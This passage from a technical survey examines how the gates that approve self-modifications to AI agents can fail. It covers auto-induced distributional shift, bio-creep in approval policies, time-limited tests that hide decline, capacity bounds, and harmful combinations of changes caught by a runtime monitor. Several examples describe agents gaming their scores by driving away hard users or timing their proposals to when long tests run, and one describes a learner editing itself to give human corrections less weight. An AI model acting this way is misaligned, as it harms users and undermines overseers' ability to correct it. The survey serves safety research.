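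In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for a stable point arrive at the version with the highest performative risk. Stable points are also easy to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a learning algorithm will converge to stability if its average loss over time is no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. So if a self-modifying system stops finding improvements, it may have found a version that is best only for the conditions it has created.

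Perdomo and colleagues assume that adopting the same version twice always produces the same distribution. But people may learn to distrust a forecast or gradually stop checking it, so the same version could produce a different distribution the second time. The theory shows that a perfectly accurate test on old records can still be a poor guide to behaviour after adoption, but someone has to measure how strongly users react to a particular system.

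### Versions that make their own tasks easier

In the forecasting example, the agent could lower its error by changing how its colleagues behaved. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learning systems exploit such opportunities. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a change may be welcome. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to reduce crashes. But a news recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

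The coding agent could benefit in the same way. Suppose half of its work comes from customers with easy bugs and half from customers with hard bugs. It repairs 90 per cent of the easy bugs and 50 per cent of the hard ones, so its overall rate is 70 per cent. If a new version is so unhelpful that half of the customers with hard bugs leave, the rate rises to about 77 per cent, although the agent is no better at repairing either kind.

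Krueger and colleagues built a simple test for this behaviour. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both if the program considers only the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The program can therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger error now.

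A program trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting its predictions to reduce the current error, did not exploit this. The result often changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection compares learners by their error at the end of an interval, so it favours those whose earlier predictions made the later task easier. The error measure was the same in both cases, and no learner had to plan ahead.

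A gate can have the same effect if it compares versions by their results after live use. A live trial is supposed to reveal effects that a replay would miss, but it also favours any version that changes its users in ways that raise its score. In a simulated news service, recommenders selected by population-based training caused faster and larger changes in users' interests. The researchers had designed the simulation so that recommenders could change users' interests, so the result shows that selection can increase these changes, but not how large they are in real services.

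Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that a learner that makes its environment easier passes the benefit to another learner. For the coding agent, the operator could rotate candidates among groups of customers during a trial, so that no candidate benefits from driving customers away. Swapping worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. A more direct safeguard is to score all versions on the same fixed mix of easy and hard bugs as well as on live work.

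### What makes a test more informative

A gate could avoid running tests by having a language model read each proposed change. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this approach on skills, which are reusable instructions or code that an agent writes for itself. When their judge compared two finished skills, its preference matched the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. It was much worse at predicting the effect of a single edit. The correlation between its prediction and the actual change was 0.39 on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical ones. *Harness-R1* (2026) similarly reports that when models edit a harness without rerunning the agent, their edits look reasonable but sometimes make the agent worse.

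Judges can improve if they learn from measured results. In *EvoGuard*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) scored a large pool of skills on household tasks in a text-based game and used the scores to train a small model to pick the better of two skills. Of 1,137 rewrites based on a single task, 42 per cent scored below the version they replaced. The model picked the better of an old and a new version 58 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent afterwards. An agent that used the trained model to accept or reject rewrites solved 56.5 per cent of its tasks, while one that accepted every rewrite solved 45.5 per cent.

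When the researchers included training pairs with nearly equal scores, where chance largely determined which skill appeared better, the agent's success rate fell by about 4 points. They also had to train a separate judge for each benchmark. A trained judge greatly reduces the work needed for each decision, but training it requires many tests beforehand, which must be repeated when the tasks change.

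Tests are also more informative when they use different tasks from the ones that prompted the change. This is a standard rule in machine learning, but *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) points out that several systems break it by validating changes on copies of the original failures or on a subset of the training tasks. Piao and colleagues found 21 skills that raised scores on training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, five kept the full gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so one task could change a skill's result.

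Training scores can mislead. In one pair of edits, a gate that chose the edit with the larger training gain would have picked the harmful one. The first edit added some general checks on files, which raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. The second changed an instruction so that it required a summary file always, rather than only when one was needed. This raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5.

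To detect damage, a gate also needs well-chosen old tasks, and the agent itself may not be able to choose them. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent predicted which tasks each of its edits would fix and which it would break. It foresaw 51 per cent of the fixes, about five times as many as random guesses would have, but only 11 per cent of the new failures, about twice as many as random guesses. If the coding agent chose which old bugs to retest, it would probably leave out most of the ones its rule was about to break. A random sample of old bugs would not have this bias. Tayebati and colleagues suggest selecting the cases most closely related to the change, but they have not tested this.

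Random samples of past work still cannot cover conditions that have not yet occurred. The transfer episodes in EvoPathBench exposed failures because the experimenters deliberately changed the conditions, and EMERGE found misalignment because its questions covered subjects outside the training data. The coding agent's operator could likewise test the rule on programs whose files depend heavily on one another, even if last month's work included none.

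An operator can also measure how informative a gate's tests are by comparing their results with later performance. This requires following up some of the rejected candidates too. In EvoPathBench, Lin and colleagues could count missed improvements only because they ran every candidate, including those the gate rejected. The coding agent's operator could likewise try a small random sample of rejected rules on a copy of the system, so that a bad rule would not affect customers.

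## Do guarantees hold over a long series of changes?

A gate can apply its rule correctly to every change and still leave the system worse after many changes. The error budget limits this risk if each version has to beat the previous one on a single score that keeps the same meaning. In practice, many gates are less strict. They accept a slightly worse candidate in return for some other benefit, or they cut tests short to save time.

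### When every update is "not much worse"

Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep when it happens in drug trials. A new drug may be cheaper or easier to take than the existing one, so a trial may only have to show that it is not worse by more than a set margin. If each trial compares a new drug only with the one before it, treatment can get steadily worse even though every drug passes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies bio-creep in diagnostic software, where the risk is greater because companies can change software much faster than drugs.

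They measure such software by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. In their simulations, an update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises. This lets a company trade a small loss on one for a gain on the other.

Suppose the original software scores 80 per cent on both sensitivity and specificity. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after both the software scores 78.75 per cent on each measure, which is worse than the original. After eight such updates, it scores 75 per cent on each.

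If version B is strictly better than A on a single score, and C is strictly better than B, then C must be better than A. But if each version only has to be "not much worse than" the last, the small losses allowed at each step can add up. For example, a gate that lets the coding agent's repair rate fall by 1 point whenever the agent gets faster could allow a fall of 20 points over 20 updates.

The decline can happen without anyone intending it. Feng and colleagues point out that a company might simplify its software to make it cheaper or easier to understand, or repeatedly fit it too closely to its training data.

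### Which earlier versions to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for approving updates:

- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Fixed** keeps the original version.
- **Reset** compares each candidate with the latest approved version, using a 5 per cent error level.
- **Baseline** compares each candidate only with the original, at the same error level.
- **BAC** requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.
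- **BABR** makes the same comparisons but limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, so a company that keeps delivering real improvements gets looser error levels.

Each policy ran 50 times on several kinds of proposals. In one scenario, the proposals got steadily worse in the alternating pattern just described. In another, they improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, every proposal was 4 points better than the current version. The table shows sensitivity, and results for specificity were similar.

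| Policy | Declining proposals (final score) | Rising and falling proposals (average over the run) | Large improvements (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no better than guessing | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 76.6% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 78.7% | 75.7% |

With declining proposals, Reset lost about 7 points on both measures in about nine updates. Baseline prevented most of that loss but did worse when proposals rose and fell. Once the software had improved well beyond the original, Baseline would approve a much worse version if it was acceptable compared with the original.

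The FDA advises comparing each version with both the original and the previous one. This prevents a sudden large drop and limits how far the software can fall below the original. But software that had first gained 10 points could still lose all of them a little at a time. BAC prevents this by comparing each new version with every approved one, so the software cannot fall more than 5 points below its best earlier result on either measure without a bad approval.

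These extra comparisons do not each need a stricter error level. BAC tests a candidate against the oldest version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. A false approval can happen only if the candidate passes the first comparison it should fail, so the error level for that comparison limits the chance of a false approval across the whole list.

The last column shows that when every proposal is a large improvement, BAC and BABR approve improvements more slowly than the simpler policies because they use stricter error levels. Their protection is also temporary, because a limit of 0.2 bad approvals in every 15 steps allows about 2.7 over 200 steps. Feng and colleagues conclude that these policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving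 updates in between.

The policies also fail if the best version keeps changing. In a simulation where bad updates looked better than the current version at certain times, BAC averaged 68.7 per cent specificity, compared with 71.1 per cent for the unchanged original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such procedures control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

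### A rising measured score and a falling true score

Strict improvement at every step does not prevent a decline if the test leaves out something important. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that a gate with a time limit would accept even though each makes the system worse. With ten tasks and five updates, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
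|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 updates | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update affects two tasks that the previous version solved slowly. The new version solves one of them quickly and gets the other wrong. The gate correctly measures a gain of 1 point but cannot detect the loss, because it had already counted both slow solutions as failures. This happens without deception, and an error budget would not help, since the measured gains are real.

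The coding agent could decline like this if its gate allowed 10 minutes per bug. The original version might repair every bug by running the full test suite, but need 15 minutes each time. Updates that skipped parts of the suite would finish more repairs within the limit, but would also let through more faulty repairs on the hard bugs. The example shows that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is. It starts from an extreme case in which the original version solves everything and scores zero on the test.

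Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally testing again with a longer one. If the longer limit lets the slow runs finish, the original scores 10 and the last version scores 5, which reveals the loss. Suppose the coding agent's gate uses 100 bugs with a limit of 10 minutes each, and every tenth update is also tested with a one-hour limit per bug. Ten updates then need at most about 267 hours of testing, compared with 1,000 hours if every test used the longer limit.

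The agent can still get worse for up to ten updates before anyone notices. The operator would then have to go back to the version that passed the last long test, or run more long tests to find the bad updates. An agent that learned when the long tests took place could also adapt its proposals to that schedule. Moser and colleagues do not establish how fast it could then get worse.

### Whether the system can still learn

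A series of changes can also weaken the link between test results and true performance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses this using capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a family of prediction rules can fit. The paper measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

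A system might label numbers between −1 and 1 as plus or minus by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which changes sign at most once. It can give any two numbers any of the four possible pairs of labels, but it cannot label three numbers, in increasing order, plus, minus, plus. Its capacity is therefore 2. A polynomial of degree *d* changes sign at most *d* times, so its capacity is *d* + 1.

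Suppose the system has 20 examples and raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this improves its score on them. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any 20 labels perfectly, even if they came from coin tosses. Each increase may therefore look like an improvement even if the system has only memorised noise. Switching to a faster method of finding the polynomial would not have this effect, because the set of available rules would stay the same.

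Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general learning guarantee if and only if everything it could turn into has bounded capacity. The guarantee is that a fixed number of examples, whatever the distribution of the data, is enough for the system to get close to the best rule it could reach, with high probability. The number of examples needed to get within a given distance of that rule grows roughly in proportion to the capacity.

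The bound on capacity is necessary. Suppose the capacity is unlimited and the system has 1,000 examples. Then there is a set of 2,000 inputs that the rules available to the system can label in every possible way, and the system has seen labels for at most half of them. If the true labels are random, it can only guess the rest, and it will get about half of those wrong. Its error on the whole set will average at least 25 per cent, even though one of the available rules makes no errors. The same argument works for any number of examples.

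The bound has to cover all reachable rules together. Suppose each version of a system contains only one fixed rule. Each version then has a capacity of 0, because it cannot label even a single input in two ways. But if the system's changes could lead it to any rule, the full set of reachable rules would have unlimited capacity.

A real agent has finite memory, so its capacity is finite, but that capacity may still be too large for a useful guarantee. With a fixed model and random seed, the coding agent's behaviour depends on its instruction file. If the file can hold 10,000 characters chosen from 100 symbols, the capacity could be as high as about 66,000. A few hundred test bugs could not support a guarantee for every possible file. Capacity has to be small compared with the amount of data.

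### A margin and a cap on capacity

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that they call Two-Gate. Before looking at the validation data, which are separate from the training data, the designer chooses a family of rules with limited capacity. The first gate rejects any candidate outside that family. The second compares error rates on the validation data and requires

measured error of candidate ≤ measured error of incumbent − (2ε + τ)

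Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is the smallest improvement the designer wants. The margin includes 2ε because measurement may overstate the incumbent's error by up to ε and understate the candidate's by up to ε. Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so a candidate must lower the measured error by 0.05. If the measured error falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the incumbent's true error is at least 0.28 and the candidate's is at most 0.27, so the true improvement is at least 0.01.

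Because ε covers every rule in the family at once, the system can reuse the same validation data however many changes it makes. The probability that any of the gaps exceeds ε does not grow with the number of tests. This is a real advantage over the gate of Wu and colleagues, which draws fresh tasks for every test, but the size of the family determines how much data the system needs at the start. For a family of *N* rules, a standard bound gives the number of validation cases as

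*n* = ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, a list of a million possible instruction files would require about 22,000 bugs. Allowing every possible file of 10,000 characters would require about 58 million.

The rule also limits how many changes the system can adopt. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, the system can adopt at most 20 changes that each reduce the error by 0.01.

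The guarantee assumes that the data come from one unchanging distribution and that the gate stays fixed. Wang and colleagues say that a system allowed to edit its gate would have to show that each edit preserves the cap, and they do not claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gate. If several parts of an agent can change, separate caps on its memory and tools may not limit what it can do with both together. The designer therefore needs a cap on the combination, but nobody has a practical way to calculate a tight one for a complex agent.

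A system that crosses the boundary loses the guarantee but will not necessarily fail. Large neural networks often do well on new data despite having far more capacity than the worst-case theory allows. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that there is no general reason to expect the same success from a system that keeps expanding what it can become. Their proof that a system will keep increasing its capacity applies to fewer cases, because it assumes that the system is rewarded for capacity itself.

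Changes can also damage learning by removing memory. A learner that can store only 100 different internal states can produce at most 100 different prediction rules. Those 100 rules cannot come arbitrarily close to every rule of the form "answer yes above this number", even though that family has a capacity of only 1.

A system may lose its ability to learn from people while still doing its usual work well. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and edits itself to give the corrections less weight. If ten edits each reduced that weight by a third, less than 2 per cent of it would remain. Tests of the learner's present behaviour might show no change, so the paper recommends also testing how the learner responds to a new correction.

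### Making gains on failures outweigh losses elsewhere

Cai and colleagues also call their rule Two-Gate, but it has nothing to do with capacity. It is the rule described earlier, which requires enough gain on failed tasks and limits change elsewhere. Let *Z* be the incumbent's failure rate, *L* the amount that the failed tasks add to the overall score, and δ the largest allowed average change on other tasks. If all of that change turned out to be a loss, it would lower the overall score by (1 − *Z*)δ. The true gain is therefore at least

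*L* − (1 − *Z*)δ

Suppose the coding agent fails 20 per cent of its tasks, and a new rule raises its average score on those tasks by 0.3. Then *L* is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If δ is 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. If δ is 0.08, the loss on the other tasks could be as large as 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. This is more than *L*, so the condition does not guarantee an improvement, and the rule might make the agent slightly worse.

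The gate only has estimates of these quantities, so it also subtracts an allowance for measurement error. If the estimate of *L* could be wrong by 0.005, and the estimates of the failure rate and the average change by 0.01 each, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.02 to

0.06 − 0.005 − (0.8 + 0.01) × (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.0064

Cai and colleagues prove that these guaranteed gains add up over a series of updates. Suppose the system makes 50 attempts, and each has at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a candidate passes without achieving its guaranteed gain. Then, with probability at least 95 per cent, the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains from all adopted changes. Ten adopted changes with a guaranteed gain of 0.0064 each would raise the true score by at least 0.064. The attempts need not be independent, but the scoring rule and the distribution of users' tasks must stay the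 same. If the tasks change gradually, the guarantee shrinks by an amount that depends on how much they change in total.

A change that improves the average may still hurt some users. If one customer sends 10 per cent of the tasks that the agent used to do well, an average loss of 0.05 on those tasks could come entirely from a loss of 0.5 on that customer's tasks. Cai and colleagues also offer a stricter condition that limits the average change for every group above a chosen size. In the worst case, protecting groups as small as 10 per cent requires about ten times as much data.

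### Why this guarantee reaches a ceiling

As the agent improves, too few failures remain to outweigh the largest allowed loss, so the gate eventually stops accepting changes. If tasks either pass or fail, *L* cannot exceed the failure rate *Z*, so the gate can accept a change only while *Z* > (1 − *Z*)δ. With δ = 0.05 and perfect measurement, the gate rejects every change once the failure rate falls to about 4.8 per cent, even one that repairs every remaining failure and breaks nothing. Reducing δ to 0.01 lowers this threshold to about 1 per cent, but the gate then rejects every candidate that changes other results by more than 0.01 on average.

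Cai and colleagues' second rule, Measured-margin, raises this ceiling by subtracting each candidate's measured losses instead, but it needs increasingly precise tests. In the worst case, halving the remaining distance to a perfect score at least doubles the expected number of test runs that any reliable gate needs. In the tests that Cai and colleagues analyse, each halving would roughly quadruple both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task, so the total number of runs would be about 16 times as large.

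A gate may stop accepting changes long before it reaches the ceiling. Cai and colleagues generated harness changes in three ways for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, with 96 outputs from each. On separate tasks, about a third of the 288 outputs appeared to meet the targets for gains on failures and limited change elsewhere. The gate, which had 48 validation tasks for each group of problems, accepted only two outputs.

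Some of the apparent successes may have been luck, since each agent tried each separate task only three times. But further analysis supported at least one rejected candidate, which gained at least 0.0556 on the separate tasks. In the original validation, its estimated contribution on failed tasks was 0.146, well above the target of 0.05. The gate rejected it because the lower limit of that estimate was only 0.038. More test data might therefore have helped this system more than better proposals.

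### Changes that are harmful only in combination

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that are safe separately but unsafe together. In its example, one update adds a user named Bob to a group that may access bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Bob can get into the account only if the agent has both updates.

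The coding agent could have a similar problem. Suppose it adopts a rule to test only the file it edited, because a colleague runs the full suite before installing any repair. Later it gets a tool that installs repairs as soon as the agent's own tests pass. Either change alone would be safe, because the colleague or the agent would still run the full suite before a repair was installed. Together they let the agent install repairs that break other files.

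To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues ran an agent with neither of two updates, with each update alone, and with both. The updates affected different parts of the harness and came from existing methods for improving memory, prompts, skills or tools, with no attacker involved. The researchers kept only cases in which the first three versions were safe and each update alone preserved the agent's ability to do its task. They counted a failure if the agent with both updates broke a safety rule, and checked its actions to confirm that the combination was responsible.

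The study also tested groups of three updates in all eight combinations. A group's failure counted only if each update was safe alone and every pair was safe together.

| Benchmark | Failures from two updates | Failures from three updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not analysed |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

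The 18 failures from three updates show that even testing every pair is not enough. The percentages are weak evidence of how common such failures are in ordinary use, which Zhang and colleagues did not set out to measure. The AgentDojo cases all came from variants of one request to calculate a refund, and combined a single new tool with one of ten memory or prompt updates, so the 22 failures are closely related. All the agents also used the same language model.

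A gate that tests the whole candidate will normally test a new update together with all earlier ones. But it will detect a harmful combination only if some test task uses the relevant updates together. If a combination matters in one task out of 500, a test on 300 random tasks has a 55 per cent chance of including no such task. Even if the test includes one, a single serious failure may hardly affect the average score, so a statistical certificate of improvement can be valid although the latest update has made the agent dangerous.

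Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and tools each have ten possible states, there are 1,300 ways to combine states from two or three of them. With 100 states each, there are more than a million, and adding one more state to any part creates another 10,200.

Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations of changes while the agent is working. Their monitor keeps a map of changes that might affect one another. When all the changes in a mapped combination become active at once, it checks the agent's next action before the action takes effect. Retesting the whole harness after each update still allowed 12 of the 43 failures from pairs of updates, while the monitor allowed three. Checking every action allowed only one, but it added 81 to 140 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 33 for the monitor.

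The monitor checks only the combinations on its map, and a small language model helps select them. On AgentDojo, when Zhang and colleagues narrowed the search for related changes, the number of failures the monitor missed rose from two to four.
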